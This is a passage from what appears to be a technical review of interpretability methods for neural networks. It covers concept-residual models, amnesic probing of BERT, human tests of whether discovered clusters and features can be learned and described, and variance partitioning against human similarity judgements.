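The results are harder to interpret when the concepts are incomplete. A perfect CIFAR-100 model could have the group as its concept and, as its residual, a number from 1 to 5 that picks out the class within the group. Nothing would leak, because the number is independent of the group. Shuffling the residuals would reduce accuracy to 20%, and shuffling the groups would reduce it to 5%. The number 3 might mean "lobster" in one group and "bus" in another, so people looking at all the images with a 3 would find nothing in common. They could recognise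 the distinction only by looking within one group at a time.

Training can discourage leakage. Zabounidis and colleagues compare whitening with penalties on the covariance and on the estimated mutual information between concepts and residual. Whitening and the covariance penalty remove only linear dependence, so they have the same weakness as linear erasure. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) instead penalises the model for relying on the extra pathway. This makes the model easier to follow, but the pathway becomes less useful for finding what the concepts lack.

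### Correcting a concept when the residual stays the same

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the concepts are incomplete, because an accurate model has to get the missing information from somewhere. He considers this harmless as long as the model still responds properly to corrections. To encourage proper responses, he adds a training term that penalises errors made after all the predicted concepts have been replaced with the true ones. The bird model with 500 unnamed numbers was trained this way. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were also in the top five of the model without a residual. Two runs of the model without a residual had 4.5 in common, while a version with the residual but without the training term had only 2.0 in common with that model.

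In practice, people rarely correct every concept. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of correcting only some. They trained bird models on 80 sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error, but in 91.2% of the orders the error was at some point higher than before any correction. Adding a term that penalises each harmful step reduced this share to 51.4%. The increases in error were mostly small, and accuracy before correction stayed near 78% in all versions.

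Verghese and colleagues suggest that the classifier learns to rely on particular combinations of predicted concepts and residual, including typical errors. Correcting one concept without changing the residual creates a combination that may never have appeared in training. Corrections did harm more often when the concept set left out more of the information needed for the task.

Marcou and colleagues address this by making the residual change along with the concepts. For each image, their model predicts a joint Gaussian distribution over concept values *z_c* and residual values *z_r*, with means *μ_c* and *μ_r* and a covariance matrix *Σ*. When someone corrects the concepts, the mean of the residual becomes

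*μ_r* + *Σ_rc Σ_cc*⁻¹(*z_c* − *μ_c*)

If a concept has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with a residual variable, raising the concept by 2 raises the expected residual by 1. If the covariance is zero, the expected residual does not change.

With all 22 bird concepts corrected, the model's accuracy exceeded 90%. This result is more informative than the uncorrected 68.2% in the table because it is above the 84.9% that the true concepts support alone. Misread concepts can't explain the accuracy above 84.9%, so the residual must add information that the 22 labels lack.

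The size of the residual mattered less than the training. With 500 residual variables instead of 20, corrections hardly changed the accuracy of a model trained without Espinosa Zarlenga's term, but worked about as well as with 20 in a model trained with it. It is less clear how much the Gaussian contributes, because no baseline combined the same training with a fixed residual. Marcou and colleagues also note that concepts and residual can vary together across images through their predicted means even when their covariance for each image is small, in which case a correction would barely move the residual.

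### Removing a property and watching the output

Concept bottleneck models show whether a set of labels is enough for a task. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether an existing network uses a particular property by removing that property and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. They used iterative nullspace projection to remove grammatical properties from BERT's final vectors, then let BERT predict words from the altered vectors.

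Removing directions can harm predictions even if the network doesn't use the property, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives the results in per cent. BERT's word accuracy before any removal was 94%, which is high because in this version of the test it also received the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without property | Word accuracy without random directions |
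|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could easily detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not hurt performance. Removing basic parts of speech caused a drop of 32 points, compared with about 4 for random directions. Removing grammatical relations caused a drop of 87 points, but this meant deleting 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, and deleting 738 random directions was almost as destructive. The random control is therefore necessary to interpret the drop. Probe accuracy did not predict the damage across the six properties, although six is a small sample.

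The average can hide large differences between inputs. In a version of the test where BERT guessed hidden words from context, removing information about basic parts of speech cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%.

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether the removal took out more than intended. They gave the property back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for basic parts of speech, but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

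The same procedure works for a dimension without a name, using its scores in place of labels. However, a leading principal component has more variance than a typical random direction, so deleting it changes the vectors more. The random control should therefore use the same number of directions, with about the same variance.

### What redundancy can hide

A network may still use a property even if removing one dimension that encodes it changes nothing. Suppose two neurons are both +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and the next layer outputs "square" when their sum is positive. Switching off either neuron leaves every output the same, so the network's dependence on shape shows only when both are off. Projecting out the direction that the two neurons share removes both copies, but it misses nonlinear copies and copies in other layers.

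Such copies seem to be common in BERT. Elazar and colleagues needed 22 rounds of projection before linear probes could no longer detect basic parts of speech in the final vectors. When they removed this information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had apparently recovered it from nonlinear traces or from the surrounding words. Removal from the upper layers was harder to undo, and later probes lost 17 to 46 points.

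The choice of layer also matters, because BERT may have finished using the phrase boundaries by the final layer. When words were hidden, removing the starts of phrases did the most harm in layers 5 and 7, though the effect was small, and removing the ends did the most harm in layer 6. A convincing negative result therefore requires removing the property at several layers, both one at a time and all at once.

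A test can also miss that a network uses a property, depending on which output it measures. An ImageNet classifier that distinguishes beach volleyball from indoor volleyball will answer "volleyball" for both. Removing the distinction won't change that answer, but it may change the probabilities for "seashore" and other classes. Elazar and colleagues therefore measured the change in BERT's whole probability distribution over words as well as its accuracy. Networks trained without labels have no classes to predict, so whether they use a dimension depends on the task researchers choose for them, such as finding a photograph's nearest neighbours.

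## Whether people can learn and describe a discovered grouping

A network may rely on a grouping that nobody looking at the pictures would notice, so testing whether people can recognise it takes a separate experiment. The simplest is to show people a cluster of pictures and ask what the pictures have in common. This gives weak evidence, because people find an answer for almost any set of pictures.

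In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the handwritten digits that most activated a single unit shared an obvious feature, such as a diagonal straight stroke, but the digits furthest along randomly chosen directions formed groups that looked just as meaningful. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that the sentences that most activate a neuron often follow a clear pattern within one collection of texts, although the neuron encodes something far more complex. Asking people for explanations can also hinder learning. In two experiments in *The hazards of explanation*, people who had to explain the categories they were learning looked for broad patterns and learned less well when those patterns had exceptions.

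People can also be confident in their descriptions of features and still disagree with each other. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants described features that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision networks, and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, but their descriptions of those features agreed least.

Asking people which of two new pictures belongs to a group largely guards against names that fit only by chance. Suppose someone looks at ten randomly chosen photographs, notices that seven contain something round, and calls the group "round things". The next random member is no more likely to contain something round than any other photograph, so the name won't help the person pick it out, and they will be right only half the time.

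### Learning a cluster from ten photographs

In their 2020 study of SeLa and MoCo, Laina and colleagues showed participants ten photographs from a cluster and two new ones, only one of which came from the same cluster. The participants had to pick that one. A cluster's learnability is the share of correct choices:

*C(X_c)* = P[*h*(*X̂_c*, *x_z*, *x*₁₋*_z*) = *z*]

Here *X̂_c* is the sample of ten photographs from cluster *X_c*, *x*₀ is another photograph from the cluster, and *x*₁ is one from outside it. A coin flip *z*, 0 or 1, determines the order of *x*₀ and *x*₁, and *h* is the participant's guess at *z*. Describability is the same quantity with a short description *D_c* in place of the ten photographs. Random guessing would score 50% on both measures.

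The researchers compared these scores with each cluster's purity, which measures how closely it matches a single ImageNet class:

*Π* = 1 − *H* / log 1,000

*H* is the entropy of the ImageNet labels in the cluster. Purity is 1 if all the photographs have the same label and 0 if all 1,000 labels are equally common. The scale is lenient, since an even mixture of two labels still has a purity of 0.90. A purity between 0.5 and 0.6 corresponds to an even mixture of 16 to 32 labels.

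Each method had 3,000 clusters. For each method, the researchers tested ten clusters from each of seven purity bands. They also tested 20 ImageNet classes. They made 20 trials for each cluster in each version of the test and gave every trial to three people. By the paper's count, 25,829 participants answered about 12,000 different trials. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for SeLa.

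| Purity | Examples, random alternative | Examples, similar cluster | Human description | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 84.2 | 78.7 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 60.0 | 95.3 | 93.3 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 | 63.2 | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 65.3 | 95.8 | 94.8 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 | 63.8 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
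| ImageNet classes | 99.0 | – | 95.6 | – |

People learned clusters of purity 0.5–0.6 almost as well as ImageNet classes (97.2% against 99.0%) when the alternative was a random photograph. So people can evidently recognise many groupings that match no single ImageNet label.

Some of these groupings may still fall within the label set. Purity treats every pair of labels as equally different, so an even mixture of 20 dog breeds has a purity of 0.57, although anyone would recognise it as dogs. Both networks had many clusters that mixed breeds and grouped dogs by fur colour, setting or pose. A cluster can also be learnable without having a single theme. If half of its photographs showed babies and half showed tennis balls, ten examples would almost always include both, and participants could easily reject a photograph of a bridge.

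The third column of the table shows results from a stricter test, in which the wrong photograph came from the cluster whose average vector was closest to that of the cluster being tested. For purity 0.5–0.6, accuracy fell to 71.8%. Assuming people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in about 44% of trials. For MoCo clusters in the same band, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 62.5%, which means people knew the answer in 25% of trials under the same assumption. Many of the fine divisions are therefore hard to learn from ten examples.

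Even the purest clusters did badly on this test, probably because both methods divide the photographs into three times as many groups as ImageNet has classes. The nearest cluster often shows the same kind of thing. Some divisions are still visible, such as the one SeLa makes between portraits of snow leopards and pictures of the whole animal. There is no equivalent score for ImageNet classes to compare these with, and people without special knowledge would presumably struggle with similar dog breeds too. The differences between bands are also less reliable than they look, because each score comes from only ten clusters.

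The two networks' clusters overlapped more with each other than with ImageNet classes, and the number of clusters does not explain this. When the researchers sorted MoCo's vectors into 1,000 clusters, as many as ImageNet has classes, the overlap was 46.4 with SeLa's clusters and 39.5 with ImageNet's classes. However, on the adjusted Rand index, another standard measure, SeLa's clusters matched ImageNet's classes (8.3) better than they matched these 1,000 clusters (6.8).

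SeLa and MoCo are old networks, and newer ones may be harder for people to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that neither larger networks nor larger training sets made single units easier to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* asked people to click where a feature appears in a new picture, so they could not answer by ruling out a wrong alternative. On a scale where chance is 50, a supervised vision transformer scored 86, DINOv3 and CLIP about 80, and DINOv2 71.

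### Descriptions from captioning systems and language models

A good description has an advantage over examples, because researchers can use it to annotate new pictures and turn the discovery into an ordinary label. Laina and colleagues wrote descriptions by hand and also generated them automatically. They ran a captioning system on every photograph, converted the captions to vectors with a language model, and chose the caption *s* that minimised

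(average distance from *s* to the cluster's other captions) − (average distance from *s* to captions outside the cluster)

The second term penalises captions that would fit almost anything, such as "organism".

As the table shows, the automatic descriptions did almost as well as the human ones in most bands. In the lowest band, both kinds of description did better than examples, perhaps because many of these clusters consist of blurry or grainy pictures, which "low quality photo" conveys more clearly than ten photographs. The ImageNet class names did worse than examples. One reason may be that a few were ambiguous. "Admiral" and "monarch", for instance, refer to butterflies here.

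These scores come from trials with random alternatives, which are easy even with a vague description. The 3,000 SeLa clusters had only 2,136 different captions, and 27 clusters shared the caption "biological species perched on a branch". In a further test, the researchers entered each caption into a web image search and ran SeLa on the results. In 91% of comparisons, SeLa gave a picture found with a cluster's caption a higher probability of belonging to that cluster than a picture found with another caption. But it assigned only 7.9% of the pictures to the intended cluster. The captions also tended to name objects when the common property was a material or shape. A cluster of felt objects was captioned "tennis ball", and a cluster of black circles was captioned "cup of coffee".

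Newer methods use language models to describe how two sets of pictures differ. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) gives a language model a small sample from each set, has it propose differences, and checks every proposal on the full sets. The score of a proposal *y* is

*s_y* = (average of *v*(*x*, *y*) over set A) − (average of *v*(*x*, *y*) over set B)

where *v*(*x*, *y*) is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture *x* and the phrase *y*. With the two snow leopard clusters as A and B, "snow leopard" would score close to zero, and "close-up of a face" should score higher. *RadDiff* (2026) applies this approach to radiology images. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) applies it to objects cut out of traffic scenes.

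The method discards proposals whose difference is not statistically significant, but this is a weak filter for large sets. With 5,000 pictures in each set, a difference of one twentieth of a standard deviation would pass. Scoring with CLIP is a more serious limitation when searching for unlabelled structure, because a real difference that CLIP does not represent will get a low score. Automatic describers can also produce a name when there is nothing to describe. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) found that its own system defaults to labels like "patterned items" for neurons with no clear meaning.

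### Testing descriptions with human raters

Researchers have often tested a description of a neuron by asking people whether it fits the pictures that activate the neuron most. The description "Siamese cat" could pass this test even if the neuron responds to all cats. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead used pictures from the whole range of activations, and correlated the neuron's activation with people's judgements of whether the described concept was present.

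Rare concepts make this difficult. Raters in the study gave wrong answers about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 pictures, such raters will report it in about 129 pictures that lack it. Rating every picture would also have cost about $108,000. The researchers therefore favoured pictures likely to affect the correlation, then weighted the answers to correct for this selection. The study cost $720. The researchers also used SigLIP, an image–text model, to help correct rating errors.

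The average correlations were low, between 0.07 and 0.24 depending on the network, the description method and the way of combining ratings. The best method, which chose from a fixed list of concepts, averaged 0.19, while two methods based on large language models averaged about 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that the language-model methods focused on the strongest activations and produced overly specific descriptions. The best method also relied on SigLIP, which might have given it an advantage, but it still scored highest when the researchers combined the ratings without SigLIP. Some of the low correlations may be due to rating errors, or to neurons that no short description fits.

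Descriptions can do much better on selected features. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used descriptions of 30 features to predict whether each feature would be active in a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30 passages. But the features came from the 60 with the highest automatic interpretability scores, so the result does not apply to a typical feature.

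In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) tested groups of texts with a graded version of the learnability test. Participants read seven documents and 15 keywords from a group, wrote a name for it, and rated how well seven other documents fitted. Agreement between participants' ratings was 0.80 for groups based on Wikipedia's own labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For automatically discovered groups, it was 0.55 to 0.71 on Wikipedia articles and 0.31 to 0.37 on summaries of US bills.

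Hoyle and colleagues also found that the best language models could replace a single human rater. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini's predictions of a feature's activation matched those of human annotators 97.3% of the time. But the scores derived from the two sets of predictions correlated at only 0.74, possibly because most individual predictions were easy.

A high score on held-out examples doesn't always depend on the description. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) found that people could match some labels to groups of papers partly by looking for the same keywords. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a more extreme case in data from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features of language models. There, a language model reads a feature's description and a passage with some words marked, and decides whether the marked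 words fit. The software had marked an average of 3.6 words or word pieces in passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that counted the marks and ignored the description was 96.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for the language models. The rule needed to know how many marks the inactive passages had, but a version without this information was still 90.5% accurate.

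Chen then removed the clue by giving both kinds of passage similar numbers of marks. The counting rule's accuracy fell to chance. Chen retested only one of the original language models, and its accuracy barely changed, so that model had not depended on the clue. In a separate test, another model's predictions correlated at 0.33 with the features' real activations when it had the right descriptions, and at 0.01 when it had descriptions of other features. Swapping descriptions is a useful control for any describability test.

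### A matched-pair test for a residual dimension

To test a residual dimension, the two candidates should have the same value for every labelled attribute but lie far apart on the residual dimension. Neither kind of alternative in the 2020 study ensures this. A random photograph differs from the correct one in many labelled attributes, and a photograph from a similar cluster may still differ in some.

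In the earlier example with eight items, glossy red squares and glossy blue circles were at the top of the residual's leading component. If participants saw these as examples and had to choose between a glossy red square and a matte blue square, they could choose correctly by noticing that the examples included no blue squares. A choice between a glossy red square and a matte red square avoids this problem because the two differ only in glossiness.

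Matching also removes a concern about the regression itself. If two items have vectors *z*₀ and *z*₁ and the same labels *y*, the difference between their residuals is

(*z*₀ − *yB*) − (*z*₁ − *yB*) = *z*₀ − *z*₁

The subtracted part cancels, so any difference between the candidates was already there in the network's own vectors.

A researcher would find the dimension using one part of the data and take the examples and candidates from another. The ten examples should score near the top of the dimension and have varied labels. Each trial would pair a new item from the top with one from the bottom that has the same labels. Learnability is the share of correct choices, as before.

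With 2,343 labels, exact matches will be rare, so the researcher may have to match the class and as many other labels as possible. The remaining differences limit how well people could do from labels alone. Suppose 60% of the top candidates contain a person, compared with 40% of the bottom ones, and the pairing is otherwise random. Someone who always chose the picture with a person, and guessed when both or neither had one, would be right 60% of the time. A classifier given only the labels can measure this advantage across all labels, and people need to beat its accuracy on the same pairs. The researcher should also check each pair's labels by hand, because mislabelled items tend to collect at the ends of a residual dimension.

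Other controls test whether people learned anything from the examples. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, people should have scored 50% on an older forced-choice test when uninformative examples replaced the informative ones. They scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer. A matched-pair test should therefore include trials with examples from the middle of the dimension. It should also include random directions in the residual with about the same variance, since people may find those just as easy to learn. Some pairs should be closer together on the dimension, because people who succeed only with the most extreme pairs may have learned something that applies only at the ends.

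The test needs many different pairs because several people judging the same pair do not provide independent evidence about the dimension. With 400 pairs and a different person for each, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so even a true accuracy of 55% would be two standard errors above chance.

The same pairs can help people find a description. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, used a similar approach to study how judges decide whom to jail before trial. An algorithm that received only a defendant's mug shot accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. Participants then compared artificially altered faces for which the algorithm predicted different decisions, and noticed that some looked better groomed or heavier. These are ordinary descriptions, but nobody had thought to use them as labels. Ludwig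 and Mullainathan report that neither demographics nor existing psychological research explained these features.

Language models could also propose descriptions that distinguish the top candidates (set A) from their matched partners (set B). Labelled attributes would be equally common in both sets, so a phrase like "French horn" would score close to zero. New participants would then use the best description to choose between candidates in unseen pairs, while a control group would use the description of a different dimension.

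Descriptions can also be tested on newly generated images. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) tests descriptions of neurons in the visual system of monkeys by having a language model turn each description into 15 varied prompts for an image generator. A model of the neuron then predicts its response to the resulting images. Control images not based on the description had predicted responses near the median. To test a residual dimension, the researcher should generate pairs of images that have the same labelled attributes but differ in whether they have the described property. Since the labels cancel within each pair, the researcher could measure the difference between the images directly in the network's vectors.

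## Comparison with human similarity judgements

In a matched-pair test, researchers show people examples of one dimension and check whether they can learn it. Researchers can also ask people which items seem alike, without mentioning any dimension, and test whether a network's representation helps predict the answers. Category labels alone predict many of these answers, because people tend to put dogs with dogs and chairs with chairs. Researchers therefore measure how much the representation improves on the best predictions from labels alone. If it improves on them at all, the network and people share some structure that the labels lack.

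### Unique variance

The usual method is variance partitioning, which compares regressions with different sets of predictors. Each case in the regression is a pair of items, and the value to predict is how dissimilar people find them. Every label contributes a predictor that is 1 if only one of the two items has the label and 0 otherwise. The network contributes the dissimilarity between its two vectors. With *R²* as the share of variance that a regression explains,

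unique variance of the network = *R²*(labels and network) − *R²*(labels)

Suppose the labels alone explain 0.50 of the variance, the network alone explains 0.40, and both together explain 0.56. The network's unique variance is 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.06, and the labels' is 0.56 − 0.40 = 0.16. The remaining 0.34 is shared, meaning either set of predictors can account for it, so most of the network's 0.40 is not evidence of structure beyond the labels.

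The result depends on how complete the labels are. Suppose they are "dog", "bird", "car" and "chair", and people find the two animals alike and the two artefacts alike. No weighting of these four labels can capture that, so in the regression a dog differs from a bird as much as from a car. A network that separates animals from artefacts will then explain unique variance, but adding the label "animal" would remove it.

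A unique variance of zero is also hard to interpret, because people may ignore a property that the network encodes. For example, the invisible compression traces that Ramos and colleagues found in image networks would contribute no unique variance.

### Noise ceilings, reweighting and held-out items

Whether a gain of 0.06 is large depends on how much the labels left to explain. No model can reach an *R²* of 1, because people disagree with one another and the same person may answer differently the next day. The noise ceiling estimates the best score any model could reach. If it is 0.60, the labels in the example leave 0.10 to explain, and the network explains more than half of that. If it is 0.90, they leave 0.40, and the network explains 15% of that.

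Researchers often calculate an upper and a lower bound for the ceiling, as Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018) do in *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*. For the upper bound, they correlate each participant's dissimilarity table with the average table of all participants. This is a little too high, because the average includes that participant's own answers. For the lower bound, they leave that participant out of the average. For odd-one-out choices, the ceiling is the average share of people who give the most common answer to each triplet, because no model can be more accurate than one that always gives that answer.

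A network may also contain a property that people care about but give it little weight. Suppose one number in the vector records whether an object is alive, and 50 numbers record its colours. Distances between vectors will mostly reflect colour, even if people mostly care about whether things are alive. Reweighting corrects for this. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, model the similarity of images *i* and *j* as

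*s_ij* = Σ *w_k f_ik f_jk*

where *f_ik* is the *k*th number in the vector of image *i*, and *w_k* is a weight fitted to people's ratings. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary dot product.

A good score without reweighting shows that the network's overall similarities match people's, but a good score after reweighting shows only that the network contains the properties people use, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

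Peterson and colleagues collected six sets of 120 photographs, five of which each covered a single category. More than 1,200 people rated how similar pairs of photographs were on a scale from 0 to 10, with ten ratings for each of the 7,140 pairs in a set. The table gives *R²* for VGG, the best of the networks they compared.

| Photographs | Agreement between people | Fitted weights | Fitted weights, stricter control | Equal weights |
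|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Cars | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The regression fits 4,096 weights, so it must be scored on held-out data, and holding out some of the pairs is not enough. With a random sixth of the pairs held out, each photograph still occurs in about 99 of the rest, so the regression can learn what is peculiar to it. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2017) raised this objection to an earlier version of the work, and noted that the reweighted VGG in that version was worse than the original VGG at classifying new pictures of animals. In the table, the stricter control removes much of the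 gain. Without it, the fitted weights scored slightly above the agreement between people for furniture and the mixed set, which was reason to doubt those scores.

The sets limited to one kind of thing give preliminary evidence of structure beyond a label. Every photograph in the furniture set has the label "furniture", so this label cannot explain why people find some of them more alike than others. The network explains 0.35 of the variance in these similarity judgements, even under the stricter control. But the comparison does not include finer labels such as "chair" and "sofa", which might explain as much or more.

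### Networks against a detailed set of labels

Jozwik and colleagues' experiment included detailed labels. Sixteen people spent an hour arranging 92 pictures of people, animals, natural objects and artefacts on a screen, with similar pictures close together. Another 15 people wrote down visual features of the pictures, such as "eye" or "red", and categories ranging from "great dane" to "animal". A third group of 14 judged which labels applied to which pictures. After merging labels that mostly applied to the same pictures, the researchers had 120 features and 114 categories.

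They fitted a non-negative weight to each label, and to each unit or filter in every layer of two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16. Each fit used the 3,486 pairs among 84 pictures and was tested on the 28 pairs among the other eight.

In both networks, the last layer predicted people's arrangements best, and better than most models built from visual features. But the categories predicted them better than any layer of either network and came close to the noise ceiling. Broad categories like "artificial" and everyday ones like "face" were each enough to outperform the networks. Only the narrowest categories, like "great dane", did badly.

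Labels can predict the judgements better than a network does even when the network explains some variance that the labels don't. In the invented example, the labels score 0.50 and the network 0.40, but adding the network to the labels still explains a further 0.06. Two models with equal scores could explain entirely different parts of the variance. Testing whether the network adds anything therefore requires a combined model. Jozwik and colleagues fitted one and found that adding the last layer of either network to the categories made no significant difference.

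This suggests that the networks had little to add, but the test could easily have missed a small contribution, because the categories' predictions were already close to the ceiling. Adding either of the two layers before the last made predictions worse than the categories alone, possibly because the combined models had so many weights that they overfitted, which may have hidden a real gain. A better method penalises large weights separately for the labels and the network, so that the regression can shrink thousands of network weights without also shrinking the label weights.

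The judges' strategy also favoured the labels. Fifteen of the 16 reported sorting the pictures by category, and most said they used shape and colour only within a category.

### Sketches of objects and shapes without names

Researchers can remove familiar categories from the comparison by using drawings of things that have no name. *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks* (Mukherjee and Rogers, 2024) compared similarity judgements of 128 sketches of birds, dogs, cars and chairs with judgements of 64 abstract shapes. Participants saw a target drawing and chose which of two others was more like it. The researchers used these choices to place the drawings on a plane, with drawings that people found similar close together. For the sketches, these positions predicted 72.7% of new choices, close to the 73.1% rate at which people agreed with one another. Guessing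 would be right 50% of the time.

They then tried to predict the positions. For the sketches, the predictors were the category, the parts that people had labelled in each drawing, a measure of overall shape, the coarse and fine visual detail, and one of five networks. The category alone accounted for 91% of the variance in the distances between sketches. Each network alone accounted for between 43% and 84%, with CLIP the highest. No network added more than one percentage point to a regression that already contained the other predictors.

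Yet the category is a poor guide to individual choices. It helps only when exactly one of the two options belongs to the target's category. With 32 sketches in each of four categories, the chance of that is

2 × (31/127) × (96/126) ≈ 0.37

In the other 63% of triplets, the category does not favor either option. Even if people's choices always matched the category in the rest, it could predict only about 69% of their choices overall.

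The two results are compatible because most of the variance in the distances lies between the four categories. People still made consistent distinctions within each category, where coarse visual detail explained half of the variance on average and labelled parts explained 28%. Combining VGG-19's dimensions with the simpler measures explained more than 40% of the variance along both axes of the plane for dogs, cars and chairs. These last figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the procedure selected its predictors from 15 candidates using only 32 sketches per category.

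The category leaves only 9% of the variance to explain, so a network could capture much of what people notice within categories and hardly change the total explained. Computing unique variance only over pairs with the same labels would be a better test for structure beyond the labels.

For the abstract shapes, the networks added much more to the other predictors, which here were four measures of visual similarity: overall shape, overlap, coarse detail and fine detail. The table gives the share of variance in the distances that each network explained alone, and the share it added to the other predictors along each of the two axes.

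| Network | Alone | Added, first axis | Added, second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| VGG-19 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Vision transformer | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

These gains are larger than chance would produce. The regression used three numbers per shape from each network, and three random numbers per shape would explain only about 6% of the variance the other predictors left unexplained.

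However, only the sketches had category labels, such as "bird" or "chair". The shapes had none, although their designers had produced all 64 by varying four basic shapes, and people's judgements clearly followed these four families. Family labels would have been the natural equivalent, and they might have accounted for part of the 11 to 29 points. The networks evidently capture something that simple measures of shape miss, but a family label may capture it too.

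### Scenes and speech

For photographs of scenes, human labels left more for a network to explain. Groen and colleagues had 20 people arrange photographs of 30 kinds of scene by similarity. They compared three sets of predictors: the actions people said could be done in a scene (its "functions"), the objects people labelled in it, and a late layer of AlexNet. They chose the 30 kinds so that the three sets correlated only weakly with one another, at 0.23 to 0.26.

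With three sets, the partition takes seven regressions: one with all three sets, three with two, and three with one. The network's unique variance is the *R²* of the full regression minus that of the regression with only functions and objects. The full regression explained 50.3% of the variance in the average arrangement. Of the explained variance, 37.6% was unique to functions, 29.0% to the network and 1.4% to objects. The network therefore uniquely explained about 15% of the total variance (0.290 × 0.503).

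That figure depends heavily on the choice of scenes. In an earlier experiment with 311 kinds of scene, the network uniquely accounted for only 7.1% of the explained variance. When Groen and colleagues reanalysed those judgements for just the 30 selected kinds, this rose to 28.0%. Choosing images on which the labels and the network differ makes their contributions easier to separate, but the resulting percentages do not apply to ordinary collections of images. The 30 kinds also came in equal numbers from indoor, urban and natural settings, and the regression had no label for this division, so some of the network's 29% may reflect only the differences between these settings.

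The variance divided differently in brain recordings of the same participants. In two brain regions that respond strongly to scenes, about 70% of the explained variance was unique to the network and less than 3% was unique to functions. A network's unique share can therefore be large in one kind of human data and smaller in another.

Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025; journal version October 2026) applied variance partitioning to speech in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*. Nine patients with electrodes in their brains listened to half an hour of a podcast. The researchers described the recording with six sets of features, from sound frequencies to the answers to 56 yes-or-no questions about each word's meaning, and gave each set its own penalty in the regression. These features accounted for more than 95% of the brain variance that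 the earliest layers of three speech networks explained, and for more than 75% in the latest layers. The part that only the networks explained grew with depth and network size, but it could still reflect ordinary features missing from the six sets. To test this, Shimizu and colleagues suggest regressing the six sets out of the networks' representations and probing the residual.

### Coarse and fine comparisons

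Human judgements can reveal fine structure only if people compared items with fine differences. A similarity predictor built on 49 dimensions that people can interpret and name illustrates this. Researchers extracted the dimensions from 1.46 million odd-one-out judgements of 1,854 objects. A linear regression predicts an image's value on each dimension from a network's vector. The predicted similarity of two images is the probability that neither is chosen as the odd one out, averaged over all possible third images.

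This worked very well for varied objects. The researchers collected new similarity judgements of 48 objects that were not among the 1,854, and the combined predictions from eight networks correlated with them at 0.898. They also asked people to rate the 48 objects on the 49 dimensions. Similarities calculated from these ratings alone correlated with the judgements at 0.838. Adding them to the networks' predictions raised the correlation only from 0.898 to 0.900, so for this task the ratings held little useful information that the predictions lacked.

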